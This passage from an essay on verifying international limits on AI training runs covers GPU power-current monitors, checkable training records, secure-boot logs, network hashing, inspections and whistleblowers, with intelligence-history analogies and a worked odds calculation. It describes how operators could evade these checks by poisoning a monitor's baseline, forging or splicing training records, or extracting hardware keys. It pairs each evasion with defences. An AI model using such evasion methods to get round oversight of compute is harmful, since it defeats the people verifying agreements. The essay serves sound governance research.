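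Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed instead that inspectors read the operator's code once, record the chips' power use during permitted work, and later look for departures from that baseline. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 chip. The monitor had no examples of training to learn from, yet it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors together.

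The monitor's weak point was its baseline, the 340 five-second recordings of permitted work that Kimpson used to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 recordings of training, 90 seconds in total, the monitor completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. It raised no extra alarms that might have warned an inspector, and testing it on undisguised training did not expose the fault, because it still caught nearly all of that training.

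An operator could defeat a good monitor by cheating for a minute and a half while inspectors recorded the baseline. Analysts in 2007 did not have this problem, because Syria had no control over the pictures of Yongbyon that they compared with Al Kibar.

### What could take the place of the interior photographs

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. That is a fair point about predicting what a model will do, but checking a limit on the size of training runs only requires knowing how large the runs are, and evidence from inside the operation could show that.

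Training code is the easiest evidence to fake, because anyone can write code for an enormous training run without owning any chips. Inspectors on site could read the code running on the chips, which needs no new technology. But Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might still struggle to be sure they were seeing the code that was actually running.

Model weights are harder to fake, because somebody had to do the computing that produced them. Experts could roughly estimate how much computing that was from the number of weights and the model's test scores. But anyone with access to the weights can copy them, so finding a large model's weights in a data centre would not show that the operator had trained the model there, or had trained it at all.

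Internal documents, such as budgets, chip schedules and messages between engineers, could connect a run to a place and a date, but they are easy to forge. Whoever forged the Niger uranium documents got a day of the week wrong, a mistake a more careful forger would have avoided. Analysts would need to check documents against evidence the forger did not control, such as a supplier's invoices or the site's electricity use.

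A full training record is the closest equivalent to the photographs from Othman's computer. It contains the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run. Checkers can test the record by choosing random segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and repeating the training from the first checkpoint to see whether it produces the second. This takes far less computing than the original run. If a forger had invented 5 per cent of the segments, a check of 60 random segments would catch at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time.

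The repeated training may not match the original exactly, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can vary between runs. Checkers therefore have to accept small differences, though in some experiments these were much smaller than the differences caused by cheating.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to forge such a record. A forger could join segments from different runs, which random checks would probably miss because only the joins are false. To catch this, inspectors could run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights. A forger could also write "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. To make this harder, inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order of data, and test each checkpoint for memorisation of the data just used to train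 it.

Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. A random order also does not work when the model generates its own data during training.

A genuine record could still incriminate the wrong party, because a government might take the record of a run at one of its own companies and claim it came from a rival's data centre. Repeating the training would confirm that the run was real, but not where it took place. CIA analysts solved a similar problem in 2007 by matching the photographs with satellite images. Analysts could compare the times in a training record with independent measurements of the site. If the record showed that the run stopped for six hours one night, and the site's power use dropped during the same hours, that would be good evidence that the run took place there. Several such matches would be very hard to explain by chance.

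### Records and inspections under an agreement

The Mossad had to steal the photographs of Al Kibar, whereas operators under an AI agreement would hand over records of their work. Inspectors would therefore worry at least as much about missing records as about false ones.

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by comparing the computing that the operator has accounted for with the most the chips could have done. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 90 per cent of them, the remaining 7.2 million are enough to run 10,000 chips all month. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the size of the run that the agreement forbids.

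Honest records can also leave gaps. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but takes 1.5 times as many in practice. A cheating operator could use the chips for something else and claim that they spent the time repeating calculations.

The chips could keep the records themselves. A feature called secure boot would ensure that each chip runs only approved system software. The software would log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. The signed log could show, for example, that a particular program and dataset had produced a particular model. Inspectors could then check a company's claims without seeing its code.

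The scheme works only if nobody extracts the key, because anyone who had it could sign false logs. Such features have been broken before. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's security modules, despite its high security rating. They estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's chips by attaching their own devices to the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data changes. Inspectors would not need to read the traffic. They could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the hashes, which would be very hard if the operator had altered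 its records.

More simply, inspectors could require operators to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A group that size can serve a language model, but the slow links would make it impractical to train one model across thousands of chips. The hardware's design would then limit its use, which is part of what made the reactor at Al Kibar recognisable, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with existing technology. However, the limits might prevent permitted work with images and video, and better methods for training over slow links could make the limits useless.

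All of these schemes require inspectors to visit the site, if only to check that nobody has tampered with the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA offers a model, because it combines visits with cameras, samples and accounts of nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how far each of the agency's tools would carry over to AI. Accounting for material is probably the hardest to transfer, because a tonne of uranium stays the same between visits, while a chip can do thousands of different jobs in that time.

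Operators may also refuse access to protect their secrets, as Syria did. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without making governments or companies reveal such secrets. If that is right, a refusal would be more suspicious, because an honest operator would have less to lose by granting access.

Few of the technical schemes are ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect operators to be able to get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics when they analyse possible agreements. That seems wise, because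 the operators who matter most are governments with their own chip engineers and intelligence services.

Inspectors will often find something odd that doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then demand more intrusive access, and in extreme cases ask the operator to switch the chips off. An agreement would need to settle these steps in advance.

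### Insiders

People who worked on a prohibited run could describe it without any new technology, and there might be many of them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three well-known models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably left out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers, some of whom might also notice a violation.

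Suppose each person who knew of a violation had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year would be about 94 per cent with 287 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government would therefore try to keep the group small, which automation would make easier, and to choose people it trusted, which would lower each person's chance of reporting.

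Many employees would not know that their work broke an agreement. A technician might know only that a group of chips ran one job for three months. Inspectors could show her what the operator had declared about those chips, and she could tell them whether it was true. Employees would need a safe place to talk. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something.

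Insiders can also lie or be mistaken. An engineer who correctly described a data centre's layout would, like Curveball, have shown only that she had been there. Details of the run, such as when it began, how many chips it used and when it failed, would be better evidence because inspectors could compare them with power records she had never seen. Rewards would encourage people to come forward but might also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

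### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, like those in the calculation for Al Kibar. Suppose that inspectors know about a large data centre, and that the odds of it doing prohibited AI work are 1 to 20.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of prohibited work afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Enough power use for a prohibited run | 1.5 | 1.5 to 20 | 7% |
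| Known AI researchers working there | 2 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
| An authenticated training record of a run above the limit | 200 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

The power use and the researchers have low ratios because permitted projects often have both. Multiplying the two ratios probably overstates the evidence, since a permitted site that uses a lot of power for AI is also likely to employ well-known researchers. If the ratio for the researchers, given the power use, were only 1.2, the odds before counting the training record would be 1.8 to 20, a probability of 8 per cent. The record would still raise the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

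Authentication makes a much larger difference. Suppose the record came from a rival government, and nobody had repeated any of the training or matched the record to the site. If such a record had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing without a prohibited run, its likelihood ratio could be at most 20. It would then raise the odds of a prohibited run from 3:20 to at most 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent.

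The operator's declaration can matter as much as the record. If the operator had declared the site for inference only, the rhythm of a large training run would contradict that declaration. With the ratio of 96 from the simulated data centre, the odds would rise from 3 to 20 to about 14 to 1, or 94 per cent, even without a training record. If the operator had permission to train smaller models there, the same rhythm would leave the odds close to 3 to 20. Inspectors should use a ratio lower than 96 until someone has tested the method on real data centres.

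The training record would show that the operator had broken a limit on size. It would be much weaker evidence of whether the model was for a weapon, a medicine or a chatbot, unless the data or the operator's documents revealed its purpose. Inspectors would need to state their confidence about the purpose separately, as Hayden did when judging whether Syria's reactor was for weapons, and that confidence could easily be low even when they were sure about the training run.
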